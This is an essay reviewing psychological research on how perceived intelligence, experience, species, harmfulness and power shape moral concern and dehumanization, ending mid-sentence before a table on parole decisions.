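*Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology* (Theriault and Young, 2014) describes how Sytsma and Machery varied agency and experience separately and asked participants to judge whether scientists could perform lethal experiments on various beings. Only experience affected judgments about monkeys, while only agency affected judgments about a newly discovered alien race. When the question was about a single alien, agency again affected judgments, and experience had a small effect.

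Theriault and Young suggest that experience may matter more when people think about individuals than when they think about groups. Sytsma and Machery define agency as complexity of "cognition and lifestyle", which is broader than intelligence. Their participants may have been reluctant to destroy a civilization, which monkeys don't have.

Spanish debates about the conquest of the Americas also centered on agency. At Valladolid in 1550 and 1551, Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that Spain could rightfully enslave the native peoples because they were uncivilized. Bartolomé de las Casas replied that they had sophisticated societies, languages and laws. Theriault and Young point out that neither side emphasized whether the victims could suffer. Standing Bear, by contrast, appealed to the pain in his hand.

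Theriault and Young suggest that agency might matter because when a rational person complains of mistreatment, others have to answer the complaint or justify ignoring it. Parents, by contrast, feel free to overrule a child who complains that being made to eat broccoli is mistreatment. On this view, a being that seems unintelligent may lose its say in how others treat it, even if they still care about its pain.

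Most of this evidence comes from Western participants. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing Across Six Diverse Cultures* (2026) surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, a being's moral standing was most strongly related to its perceived capacity for pleasure and pain.

The effect of perceived intelligence on moral concern may also depend on the kind of harm. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) had 161 British students rate the minds of 11 animals and 11 kinds of people, and say whether torturing or painlessly killing each one would be worse. Killing seemed worse relative to torture when students saw more agency in the target, while torture seemed worse when they saw more capacity for experience. The agency finding makes sense if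 death is bad partly because it ends someone's plans.

However, another experiment with 163 students asked about torture and killing separately. Perceived experience strongly predicted how severely the students judged both, and perceived agency added nothing to the prediction. This doesn't quite show that intelligence is irrelevant, because ratings of experience and agency correlated at 0.82, and the experience questions covered compassion, guilt and empathy, which people tend to associate with more sophisticated minds.

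### Harmfulness

Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Cruel nature*, argue that a harmful disposition affects moral standing at least as much as intelligence or the capacity to suffer. According to Faunalytics' *Cruel Nature*, a summary of the paper by an animal advocacy research group, Americans in four online surveys judged photographs of real animals, an invented alien species and a stray dog in their neighborhood. They gave harmful animals less moral standing, and differences in perceived intelligence or suffering didn't explain this. Participants responded to an animal's disposition to do harm rather than its ability to, and they cared mainly about harm to humans.

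This resembles the role of warmth in stereotypes of human groups. It also complicates any link between intelligence and concern, because disapproving of others can lead people to think less of their minds. In *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza attribute wrongdoers' lower moral standing to the lesser agency that people see in them. But people could instead decide first that wrongdoers deserve little concern and then judge their minds to be lesser.

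### Species membership

People might value humans above animals because humans are more intelligent, or just because they are human. Philosophers call the second attitude speciesism. To separate these reasons, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues asked Americans which of two individuals they should save from a fatal disease (*Humans first*, 2022).

In the first study, 250 participants read about humans with impaired mental capacities and chimpanzees with the same capacities. The less capable humans and chimpanzees lacked self-awareness, couldn't plan and didn't feel grief or guilt. The more capable ones had some language and could make basic plans. All could suffer equally. When both were less capable, 77% of participants prioritized the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable than the human, 66% still prioritized the human, and only 14% chose the chimpanzee.

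The second study, with 253 participants, added individuals with ordinary human capacities and others with extraordinary ones. These are the averages for choices between a human and a chimpanzee:

| Which had the greater mental capacity | Would save the human | Equally right to save either | Would save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
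| The chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Mental capacity had a substantial effect, since the share who would save the human fell by more than 30 percentage points from the top row to the bottom. But if mental capacity were all that mattered, almost everyone in the middle row should have been indifferent, and the bottom row should have been the reverse of the top one.

Participants may not have fully believed in a chimpanzee with a superhuman mind. Caviola and colleagues excluded people who rated a chimpanzee's capacities below those of an equally capable human, and in the first study the pattern was the same with or without them. More importantly, "mental capacity" in these studies included moral judgement and complex emotions, so its effect isn't necessarily an effect of intelligence.

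Some philosophers argue that an individual's moral standing depends on what is typical of its species, which would explain why people protect humans with severe cognitive disabilities. Caviola and colleagues tested this idea with 559 people, some of whom read about extraterrestrials called Atlans. Typical Atlans were as intelligent as humans in one version and much less intelligent in another. Participants put humans first about equally often in both versions (55% and 60%, not a statistically reliable difference).

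Participants favored humans over monkeys (85%) much more often than over Atlans, even the less intelligent ones. Neither monkeys nor Atlans are human, so people must care about more than whether someone is human. Perhaps they are used to ranking monkeys, but not Atlans, below people.

Speciesism can also mean two things. Many participants in later studies thought that every individual should put its own species first, so a chimpanzee should save chimpanzees. This view resembles loyalty to one's family and doesn't imply that humans are worth more. But some participants seemed to regard humans as more valuable in an absolute sense.

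Myers and colleagues found that whether a victim was human mattered more to students' judgments of killing than of torture. Once the researchers accounted for how much a victim could feel, knowing whether it was human improved their predictions of how severely students judged killing, but not torture. The difference between the two harms was very small, though, and the only human victim in that experiment was an unspecified "person".

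Children put less weight than adults on the difference between humans and animals. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 adults and 5- to 9-year-olds to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Almost all adults chose one human over 100 dogs or pigs. Children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued one dog's life as much as one human's. They valued pigs less than dogs, but most would still save ten pigs over one person.

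Children evidently don't start out ranking humans and animals as adults do, but that alone doesn't show that they are less speciesist. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Becoming speciesist* that people base moral judgements on both species and cognitive capacity. Children might therefore differ from adults because they care less about intelligence, or because they see a smaller gap in intelligence between humans and dogs.

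### Eating animals and doubting their minds

How much mind people see in others affects their concern for them, but people may also see less mind in others because of what they want to do to them. Most people like animals and also eat them. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) proposed that meat eaters reduce the resulting discomfort by doubting that the animals they eat have much of a mind.

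Jacobs, Wang and colleagues' *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024) repeated two of the three original studies with 959 meat eaters. Each participant rated eight of 32 animals. Across the animals, those that people were more willing to eat had lower ratings for mental capacity (*r* = −0.45). This could mean that people doubt animals' mental capacity because they eat them, or that they avoid eating animals they think have more of it.

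In the other study, an experiment, participants saw a lamb and a cow and read that one would move to another paddock to graze and the other would go to an abattoir to become meat. They rated the mental capacities of the animal destined for slaughter slightly lower (*d* = 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original study of 66 people). The estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.37. However, the grazing animal came first, so ratings might have dropped a little for the second animal anyway.

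The third study in *Don't mind meat?* tests the motive most directly, but Jacobs and colleagues didn't repeat it. It reports that people denied animals' minds more when they expected to eat meat shortly afterwards. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010), people ate either dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate the beef gave a cow less moral status, but eating beef only indirectly reduced their belief that the cow could suffer.

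People can also accept that an animal is intelligent but ignore this when judging its moral standing. Piazza and Loughnan gave 143 British pork eaters the same information about pigs, tapirs (piglike animals that people hunt in parts of Asia and South America) or trablans. The information described the animal as either more or less intelligent than it might have seemed, using dogs as a comparison. Participants believed the information about all three animals, but it changed the moral standing they gave to tapirs and trablans and not to pigs.

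British people may judge pigs and tapirs differently because they already have settled opinions about pigs and none about tapirs. A third study by Piazza and Loughnan addresses this by using only pigs. Participants predicted that learning how intelligent pigs are would make someone very concerned about them, yet participants who learned it themselves stayed relatively unconcerned. Faunalytics' *Meat Consumption, Moral Reasoning, And Age* describes a similar result with cows. Adults thought that a man named John would feel worse about eating hamburgers if cows were highly intelligent, but the same information didn't change their own judgement. Children gave the same answers for themselves as for John.

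People may overestimate how easily facts persuade others. Still, these participants seemed to think that intelligence was relevant, but didn't apply that standard to an animal they ate. Better evidence about a being's mind may therefore do little to help it if people benefit from using it.

### Less educated people and people with intellectual disabilities

Similar questions arise about people who seem less intelligent. In *Educationism and the irony of meritocracy* (2018), Kuppens, Spears and colleagues studied attitudes toward people with little education. Highly educated participants viewed them more negatively than they viewed other highly educated people, on both direct and indirect measures. Less educated participants didn't favor their own group in this way.

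Kuppens and colleagues also found that participants held less educated people more responsible for their situation than poor or working-class people, even though these are often the same people. Participants who believed more strongly in meritocracy assigned more blame. This fits the older idea that people get angry at those who could have avoided their misfortune. But it doesn't show that low intelligence itself provokes contempt, because someone who left school at 16 may seem unintelligent, lazy or politically disagreeable. People can also dislike someone without thinking that person's suffering matters less.

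In the first study by Caviola and colleagues, participants also considered which of two humans to save, one with much more limited mental capacities than the other. About two-thirds (67%) said that saving either was equally right, but 32% favored the more capable person, even though people can't reasonably blame someone for an intellectual disability. Almost nobody favored the less capable person. When the choice was between two chimpanzees, 48% favored the more capable one, so being human gave the less capable person considerable protection.

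Those participants knew that both people could suffer equally. Outside an experiment, people have no such assurance, and some have denied that this is true. The study may therefore underestimate how much being seen as less intelligent can harm someone.

Trait ratings and the Ascent scale are poor measures of attitudes toward this group, because both may count an accurate estimate of someone's abilities as dehumanization. Asking whom people would save, or whether they think someone feels pain, is more informative because respondents can acknowledge the disability without lowering the score.

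The view that torturing someone is worse than killing them could easily be misread as dehumanization. In a study by Myers and colleagues, students rated a baby, a child and a person with a severe mental disability lower in agency than other humans, and considered torturing them clearly worse than killing them, as they did for animals. But the students also tended to think torture would be worse than killing when they imagined themselves as the victim, and they rated their own agency among the highest. Myers and colleagues suggest that the students were vividly imagining the victim's pain, which is closer to empathy.

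### Whether more intelligent people are less prejudiced

Many studies have found that people who score higher on tests of cognitive ability are less prejudiced, but those studies often asked about only a few kinds of group. In *Answering Unresolved Questions About the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Prejudice*, Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford (2016) used a representative sample of 5,914 Americans and a much more varied set of groups.

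Overall, people with low and high cognitive ability were about equally prejudiced, but against different groups. Those with lower ability were more prejudiced against groups seen as liberal or unconventional, such as atheists and gay people, and against groups that people don't choose to join, such as ethnic minorities. Those with higher ability were more prejudiced against groups seen as conservative, conventional or freely chosen, such as Christians, the military and big business.

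Equally strong prejudices can do different amounts of harm. Disliking big business, which some people would call a political opinion rather than a prejudice, probably does less harm than disliking an ethnic minority. The survey measured how warmly people felt toward each group, so it can't show whether intelligent people are less likely to dehumanize others or to disregard their suffering. Its measure of ability was a short vocabulary test, which partly reflects education.

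The finding about choice may help explain the contempt that Kuppens and colleagues observed. If people with high cognitive ability are harsher toward groups whose members seem to have chosen to belong, they may be harsher toward less educated people when they think lack of education is a choice. Someone who found school easy may be especially likely to think so.

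## How power changes the way subordinates are seen

Social psychologists roughly define power as control over things other people want, such as a manager's control over her staff's pay and time off. Several have argued that this control can by itself make subordinates seem lesser, even to a manager who knows she is no more intelligent or educated than they are.

The argument starts from subordinates' greater dependence on their managers. An employee who misreads the manager's mood may lose a promotion, but the manager usually loses very little by misreading an employee's. People think about others' minds partly to predict what they will do, so the manager has less reason to do this with her employees. Her employees are also a means to her goals, so she focuses on what each of them can do for her and thinks less about what they believe or feel.

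If this is right, power should make people worse at taking someone else's perspective and more inclined to value others for their usefulness. Replications have provided little support for the prediction about perspective-taking.

### An E on the forehead

The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 paper by Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee, Ena Inesi and Deborah Gruenfeld. Students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. Each then drew a capital E on their own forehead, either so that a person facing them could read it or as if reading it themselves, which made it backwards for everyone else. The researchers took a backwards E as a sign that the student hadn't considered anyone else's viewpoint. The E was backwards for 33% of the students who had written about having power, compared with 12% of the others.

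The experiment had only 57 participants, so the gap would have disappeared if a few of them had drawn differently. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and ran similar versions online with American and British participants. Only the online American results leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio, where 1 means no effect, was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. The original percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6, which is far outside that interval, as is its inverse. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk call their evidence "mixed", but it seems to count against an effect anywhere near the original size.

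Another experiment in the 2006 paper has since been tested on a much larger scale. In the original, 42 students imagined that a colleague had emailed a friend about a restaurant the friend had recommended, calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew that the meal had been bad and the message was sarcastic, but the friend didn't. Those who had written about having power expected the message to seem less sincere to the friend than the other students did (3.74 on average, compared with 4.84), as if the friend knew what they knew.

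Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated this in *Many Labs 3* with 2,969 people, most of them students from 20 university participant pools. The two groups averaged 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 in the original. Students who wrote more about power didn't show a larger effect. The high-power average was almost exactly the same as in 2006, so the difference disappeared because the low-power students no longer seemed better at seeing things from the friend's side.

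The two replications are easy to confuse. *Many Labs 3*, by Ebersole and colleagues, tested only the sarcasm task. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists it as the only replication of the 2006 paper and records it as failed, which could give the impression that thousands of people drew Es on their foreheads.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that remembering power makes people self-centered. They are weaker evidence about the effects of actually having power, because a student who has just written about bossing a younger brother around has no power over anyone in the room, and neither task involved a subordinate.

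### Valuing people for their usefulness

In 2008, the same four researchers, with Gruenfeld as lead author, studied objectification, in the sense of treating people like objects, as means to an end. In six studies, participants with power chose whom to approach based more on usefulness than participants with little power or in a neutral condition did. Usefulness depended on the participant's own goals, and the effect was linked to having an active goal. For example, a manager who urgently needs a report written would seek out a good writer and care less than other people would about whether the writer is kind or funny.

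The studies varied the source of power, the goal and the measure of approach, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual task. But six studies from one team can't replace a large independent replication, particularly when the team's earlier paper on power has held up so poorly.

This finding also doesn't establish dehumanization. Everyone chooses a plumber for their plumbing. This becomes objectionable when the customer disregards the plumber's other qualities entirely, for instance by expecting work to continue through an injury. Preferring useful people doesn't show that the powerful see less mind in them, and using someone well can require close attention to what that person wants. Subordinates may also objectify their bosses. For example, an assistant who needs a reference has good reason to see the manager as a source of one.

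Subordinates may also come to see themselves in terms of what they can do for others and lose sight of what they want, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. If so, they will say less about their own wishes, and an inattentive manager will be even less likely to notice them.

### Managers and assistants chosen at random

Gwinn, Judd and Park (2013), in *Less power = less human?*, gave students real but very slight power over each other. About 300 undergraduates worked in pairs in two experiments. In the first, an assistant read résumés and listed each applicant's strengths and weaknesses, and a manager used the list to decide whom to hire. In the second, one student proposed how to split a pot of money, and the other could accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing.

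Afterwards the students rated each other on 40 traits. Students with more power attributed fewer uniquely human traits to their partners than their partners attributed to them. Uniquely human traits included "ambitious", "imaginative", "frivolous" and "insecure", as opposed to traits such as "passive", "timid" and "friendly", which could also describe a pet. Some of the uniquely human traits were unflattering, so liking is a less obvious explanation for the difference.

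Because the researchers assigned the roles at random, differences in who seeks power can't explain the result. That is a considerable advantage over most observations of real bosses, and over the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards abused students playing prisoners. University of Colorado Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013) points out that the prison study wasn't designed to show that power was responsible.

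However, the result is a difference between two sets of ratings. Managers may have come to see assistants as less human, or assistants may have come to see managers as more human. Jason Gwinn told the university, "We don't know whose perception is being affected." Every pair was unequal, so there were no ratings between equals for comparison.

The roles themselves may also explain the ratings, even if the students in power paid attention to their partners and had no wish to use them. A manager who picks the winning candidate has a chance to look ambitious or imaginative, but an assistant who makes lists for someone else doesn't. In the game, the recipient can only say yes or no. Students may have described fairly accurately what they saw their partner do, without taking into account that the experimenter had assigned the roles. That would still be unfair to the subordinate, and it probably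 happens often in workplaces.

### Decisions that hurt people

Powerful people also have to make decisions that cause suffering. Joris Lammers and Diederik Stapel proposed in *Power increases dehumanization* (2011) that these decisions may be easier to live with if the people who suffer seem less human. Stapel fabricated data on a huge scale, so the paper needs to be checked before its results are relied on.

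Willem Levelt, who chaired one of the committees that investigated Stapel, reported in a letter to *The Psychologist* (2013) that they had examined all 137 of Stapel's publications. They found fraud in 55 and serious evidence of fraud in another 10, together nearly half of the total. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online summary of the literature, quotes a statement in which Lammers wrote that the committee had cleared "all my work on the topic of power". Lammers had collected the data for that work alone or with co-authors other than Stapel. One joint paper with Stapel, on racism in legal decisions, contained false data, and Lammers said it was being retracted.

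This would clear *Power increases dehumanization*, but the assurance comes from Lammers, one of its two authors. In October 2011, as the scandal broke, Lammers had already vouched for all but one of the joint articles. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) compared the articles Lammers vouched for with Stapel's publications and found that the missing one was about power and income, not racism. Lammers may therefore not have known at first which article was affected. None of this suggests that Lammers did anything wrong. It is probably sensible to treat the paper as honest but give it no more weight than its small samples justify.

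Jarrett (2010), in *Power leads us to dehumanise others*, describes its three studies:

- In the first, 102 students rated how much power they felt they had, then read about Aurelia, a poor fictional country. Those who felt more powerful rated Aurelians as less civilized and more childish.
- In the second, students who had written about having power were more willing than students who had written about a supermarket visit to move Aurelian slum dwellers to an undeveloped region by force. They also dehumanized them more.
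- In the third, 50 students played a senior surgeon, a junior surgeon or a nurse. Those in more senior roles were more likely to choose the more painful and more effective of two treatments, and the senior surgeons rated the patient as more passive and less sensitive.

In the last two studies, the harsh decision statistically accounted for most of the link between power and dehumanization. Lammers and Stapel concluded that participants were justifying what they had decided, which fits with their having decided before they gave their ratings. But someone who already thought of slum dwellers as childish would be more willing to move them by force, and the statistics alone can't rule out that explanation. The surgeon study can also be read more charitably, since a good surgeon might choose the treatment that works better, and a man waiting for an operation is rather passive.

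Better support for the general idea comes from research that didn't involve Stapel or dehumanization. As *Notes on the Psychology of Power* recounts, Rustichini and Villeval (2012) asked people what would be fair in three games about money. A week later they played the games for real, then answered again. Many changed their view of what was fair to suit what they had done, mainly those who had behaved selfishly and had the stronger bargaining position. So powerful people seem to adjust their principles after the fact. It is less certain whether they also adjust their view of the other person's mind, although meat eaters appear to do something similar with their view of cows' minds.

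### When power makes people more attentive

In other experiments, power improved how people treated or understood others. Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, note that power usually makes people feel entitled but also frees them to express themselves. How people use that freedom depends on what they already wanted.

In 2001 Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh compared how power affects people with a "communal" outlook, who respond to others' needs without keeping score, and people who expect a fair return. In one experiment, participants sat in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair, then chose how to divide some tedious tasks with someone who was running late. In the professor's chair, communal people took on more of the work, while the others left more of it for the latecomer.

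In four studies published in 2009, Marianne Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall found that people with high power were better at reading others than people with low power. Feeling proud and respected explained part of the difference, and participants who adopted an empathic style of leadership did better than those who adopted a selfish one. These results directly contradict the 2006 paper. But some of these studies also worked by reminding people of power, so anyone who distrusts that method when it makes people look self-centered has the same reason to distrust it here. Seating people in a professor's chair, as Chen and colleagues did, is an equally slight manipulation.

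Overbeck and Park (2001) assigned participants roles in an email exercise, where some made decisions that affected others. Those in charge were better at telling their individual subordinates apart, but they lost some of that advantage when the instructions made them feel less responsible for those people.

### Three ways of seeing less

The contrary findings help to separate three explanations that often appear together. If powerful people don't pay attention to their subordinates, they should know little about them, and Overbeck and Park's results are evidence against this. If they regard subordinates as tools, they should know a good deal about them, but only what is relevant to the task. An owner might remember how fast each employee packs boxes but not know which of them has a sick child. Overbeck and Park's participants had to make decisions about people, so details about those people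 were useful to them. The participants' accuracy therefore fits the tools explanation as well as it fits a sense of responsibility.

Justification works differently because it begins with noticing, and caring, that someone will suffer. It should therefore appear mostly after harmful decisions, and perhaps most strongly in people with a conscience. A good test would give all participants the same power, make only some of their decisions painful, and then ask how they see the minds of the people affected. Lammers and Stapel didn't find that harsh decisions explained all of the dehumanization, and accepted that power could increase it for other reasons too.

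A distracted manager may only need a reminder that her staff have opinions. But the same reminder could make things worse with someone who is hurting people and looking for an excuse, because they would have more to explain away.

### Power that lasts

The power people hold in laboratory experiments is brief and mild. Gwinn's managers couldn't fire anyone, and they might have sat in a lecture with their assistants the next week. A prison governor, a plantation owner or the head of a family business may control the same people for decades, and such experiments can't show how that changes the way they see those people.

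Long acquaintance could help powerful people see their subordinates more fully. A foreman who has worked with the same crew for 20 years knows them far better than a student knows a stranger, and may feel responsible for them. But when power lasts, subordinates who can't leave have good reason to hide anger and laugh at bad jokes, so they seem duller and more agreeable to the person in charge than they are. In a 1972 experiment by David Kipnis, managers with strong powers over their workers tended to attribute the work to their own orders rather than to the workers' motivation. Someone who believes this for long enough may conclude that subordinates have little will of their own, and each completed order will seem to confirm it.

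Large and lasting power also produces more harm to justify. Slaveholders had to justify a way of life rather than a single painful decision, and slavery's defenders did portray enslaved people as childlike or as apes. The justification theory predicts this, but slaveholders also stood to profit from the people they enslaved and could ignore their opinions, so we can't use this history to distinguish between the three explanations.

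People usually don't gain lasting power at random. Gerben van Kleef and colleagues found that observers saw rule-breakers, such as someone who dropped cigarette ash on the floor, as more powerful. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* also reports this finding. If seeming powerful helps people gain power, some callous bosses were probably callous before they gained it.

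## Whether dehumanization causes harm

Slaveholders who likened enslaved people to apes may have been excusing cruelty they would have inflicted anyway. The more common view is that such beliefs help cause the cruelty. Landry and colleagues quote Adama Dieng, then the United Nations' special adviser on preventing genocide, who said in 2014 that the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide both started with dehumanization.

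### The causal claim

In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2021), Over breaks the idea that dehumanization causes harm into two claims. The first is that people see the victims of violence as similar to animals or other nonhuman things, and the second is that this weakens their natural reluctance to hurt them.

The claim that dehumanization causes harm can be true without holding in every case. Smoking causes lung cancer, although most smokers never get it and some nonsmokers do. The test is whether people would harm a group less if they saw its members as more human and nothing else changed. Their dislike of the group would have to stay the same, since people who deny a group's humanity usually hate it too.

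The question of whether dehumanization causes harm arises only if dehumanization is a way of thinking about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another tradition, in which dehumanizing people means treating them in ways that harm or diminish their humanity, which makes it harmful by definition.

### Over's challenges

Much of Over's evidence comes from propaganda. In a 1939 tract, the Nazi writer Hermann Esser called Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves and deceivers. A pamphlet that the Nazi propaganda office distributed in 1944 described them as an infection and also as slanderers who wanted to rule the world. Only humans swindle or slander, so Over infers that these writers thought of Jews as human, at least implicitly.

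Comparisons with animals aren't always hostile. Rwandan propagandists likened Tutsis to snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Over also suspects that Haslam's list of human qualities is flattering because participants compared humans with animals. If they had compared humans with angels, they might have listed greed, laziness and spite, which people readily attribute to out-groups.

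Over also doubts that seeming less than human puts anyone in danger. People cherish babies and pets, and Hitler adored his dogs. People also attack groups because they attribute to them qualities that only humans have, such as cunning and disloyalty. These qualities make a group look both threatening and guilty. White mobs in the American South, for example, presented lynchings as justice.

According to Over, people use animal insults because they communicate a lot at once. Calling a group "the enemy" presents it as a threat, but calling its members "lice" also makes them seem contaminating, low in status and all alike. The comparison can also suggest how to treat them, since people put oxen to work and exterminate cockroaches. So on Over's account, propaganda that uses such comparisons could cause violence even if nobody who heard it came to doubt that the victims were human.

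In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, Enock and Over (2023) tested this explanation using slurs about an unfamiliar political group. According to Landry and colleagues' summary, the slurs led participants to see the group as having undesirable but human traits, such as corruption and arrogance.

### Cruelty that needs a human victim

The philosopher Kate Manne, the psychologist Paul Bloom and Johannes Lang, who has studied violence in the Nazi camps, make a related argument from what perpetrators do. As Over presents it, people kill rats, but they don't force them to simulate sex acts or watch other rats die, and they don't kill one in public to warn the others. Perpetrators have done all of these things to human beings. Humiliation works only on someone who can feel degraded, so the perpetrators must recognize that their victims can. Manne similarly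 argues that it makes no sense to insult a rat by reminding it that it is a rat.

The argument is convincing about humiliation, but it proves less than it seems to. A perpetrator can recognize a victim's shame without caring about it, as a torturer can with pain. A camp guard who mocks prisoners is clearly aware of their minds, but many people who take part in mass killing never humiliate anyone. An official who schedules the trains, for example, may not think about the prisoners at all.

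Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020) worry in *Commentary on Over (2020)* that the point about insults can't be tested, because it treats calling people animals as evidence that the speaker doesn't see them as animals.

### The psychologists' replies

In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) accuse Over of attacking a straw man. They argue that psychologists treat dehumanization as a matter of degree and don't claim that it always leads to harm. In their view, the words "spiteful" and "disloyal" mainly express disapproval, which makes them poor measures of how human someone seems.

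Vaes and colleagues also deny that the causal claim guides the field, arguing that most studies examine other things and few draw conclusions about causes. This goes a little too far. Over points out in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* that Haslam and Loughnan titled a 2016 chapter "How dehumanization promotes harm".

Giner-Sorolla and colleagues agree that Over mostly refutes an exaggerated claim, but they concede that many theories assume, without testing it, that recognizing a humanlike mind is enough to arouse moral concern. Cruelty that exploits the victim's mind casts doubt on this assumption. They also concede that the example of the baby raises the question of whether someone needs a typical human mind to receive moral concern. They add that people's views on the moral status of an embryo depend on whether they see it as a human life. If so, counting someone as human differs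 from crediting them with a mind, and the two may affect harm differently.

The two sides also disagree about unconscious associations. Over argues that people who associate Black Americans with apes don't necessarily think the two are alike, just as a rat that has learned to associate a grey square with food doesn't try to eat the square. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues reply that an association can affect judgments even if nobody endorses it. In one of Goff and colleagues' experiments, participants exposed to ape-related words were more likely to condone police violence against a suspect, but only if the suspect was Black. This result supports the reply, though the usual doubts about such experiments apply.

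### The paradox of dehumanization

Smith holds that dehumanizers see their victims as human and subhuman at once, which would explain why dehumanizers also treat victims as guilty, scheming and capable of shame. In a reply to Manne, Smith argues that doubts about dehumanization come from expecting people's beliefs to be consistent. Smith calls this expectation "Davidsonian", after the philosopher Donald Davidson, and prefers the "Freudian" expectation that the mind is full of contradictions. A Nazi could then have believed that Jews were vermin and still blamed them for plotting against Germany.

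People do hold contradictory beliefs, but allowing for them makes Smith's theory hard to test, because neither describing victims as human nor describing them as animals counts against it. Over asks what evidence would count against it. Over also doubts that a mixture of human and animal has to be horrifying, since cartoon characters can be both without disturbing anyone. Smith could answer that the horror also requires a sense of threat, which cartoon characters rarely arouse.

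The graded answer avoids the contradiction by treating "human" as a category with better and worse examples, as Giner-Sorolla and colleagues do. A penguin, for instance, is a bird but not a typical one. People might accept that criminals plan and scheme but see them as poor examples of human beings because they seem to lack a conscience. Landry and colleagues apply a similar idea to devout Nazis, who recognized that Jews were biologically human but thought they lacked moral qualities essential to being "truly" human.

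This seems a more natural description of how people think, but it makes dehumanization hard to distinguish from disapproval. Brennan, Enock and Over (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, object that if dehumanizing people meant seeing them as less than an ideal human, we would dehumanize our closest relatives whenever we noticed their faults. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues sensibly propose that denying someone a quality should count as dehumanization only if it makes people more reluctant to include that person in the human category. Otherwise, researchers should just say that people deny others emotions or self-control.

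### Violence for gain and violence as punishment

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested a prediction that could partly reconcile the two sides. Someone who harms people for profit or convenience has no wish to make them suffer, and will find it easier to harm them if their suffering seems slight. But someone who wants to punish people needs them to feel the punishment and understand what it is for. Denying victims' minds should therefore make violence for gain easier, but not violence that seems deserved.

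Rai and colleagues defined dehumanization narrowly to avoid measuring mere dislike. They asked how capable the victims were of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating. In a survey of 187 people, participants who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshops and animal experiments (r = −0.39). But how much mind they saw in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to their approval of executing murderers and killing soldiers in war (r = −0.01).

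That comparison is uneven, partly because laboratory animals aren't people. A second survey, of 101 people, kept the violence the same by asking everyone about military drone strikes. Participants approved of the strikes more if they saw less mind in the Iraqi civilians who would be killed (r = −0.34). For terrorists from the Islamic State group, there was no reliable link between perceived mind and approval (r = 0.11).

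In an experiment, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would receive $2 million for it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half read about a 29-year-old called John who was "ambitious and imaginative, but also high-strung and insecure", and half read only about a "man". These were their average ratings of how willing they would be to do it:

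| Reason for breaking the thumb | "John" | A "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| The stranger's immoral behavior | 4.13 | 4.04 |

The description made a reliable difference only when money was the reason. However, the effect for money wasn't reliably larger than the effect for punishment (p = 0.086), so the experiment is only suggestive on the main question, whether the effect depends on the reason. Leaving out a man's name and personality also isn't quite the same as denying that he has a mind.

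Rai and colleagues also found that imagining harm can lead to dehumanization. People who imagined hurting a stranger for money then saw less mind in the stranger than people who hadn't imagined any harm (3.91 compared with 4.46). Imagining harm as punishment didn't have this effect. In a final experiment, participants who considered punishing a stranger with few human attributes came to see the stranger as *more* human. So the correlations in the surveys may exist partly because people who already approve of sweatshops or drone strikes play down the victims' minds. Brennan and colleagues found no such effect on the attribution of human emotions when they studied responsibility for climate change and for the exploitation of textile workers, but they didn't ask participants to imagine profiting from a particular person's pain.

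### Punishing criminals

In 2013 Brock Bastian and colleagues reported that participants who saw criminals as less refined, less rational or colder wanted harsher punishments for them. They concluded that participants viewed criminals as "subhuman and beastly". But the human qualities in their measure were also good qualities, a weakness shared by much of the research on emotions.

Brennan, Enock and Over ran six studies to separate the two. In the first two, with 100 participants each, they found the same pattern as Bastian's group for both violent criminals and thieves. In the next two, with 130 participants each, half of the participants rated criminals on desirable human traits and half rated them on undesirable human traits, such as "corrupt", "arrogant" and "bitter". Participants were more lenient toward criminals they rated lower on the undesirable traits, but they should have been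 harsher if denying people human traits leads to harsher punishment. For every 10 points higher they rated thieves on these traits, they recommended a punishment about 6.5 points harsher on a 100-point scale. For every 10 points higher on desirable traits such as "civilized" and "moral", the recommended punishment was about 4.3 points milder.

The last two studies were experiments in which 136 people each decided whether to release prisoners on parole. In one, the descriptions used traits that were either unique to humans or shared with animals. Support for parole, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged as follows:

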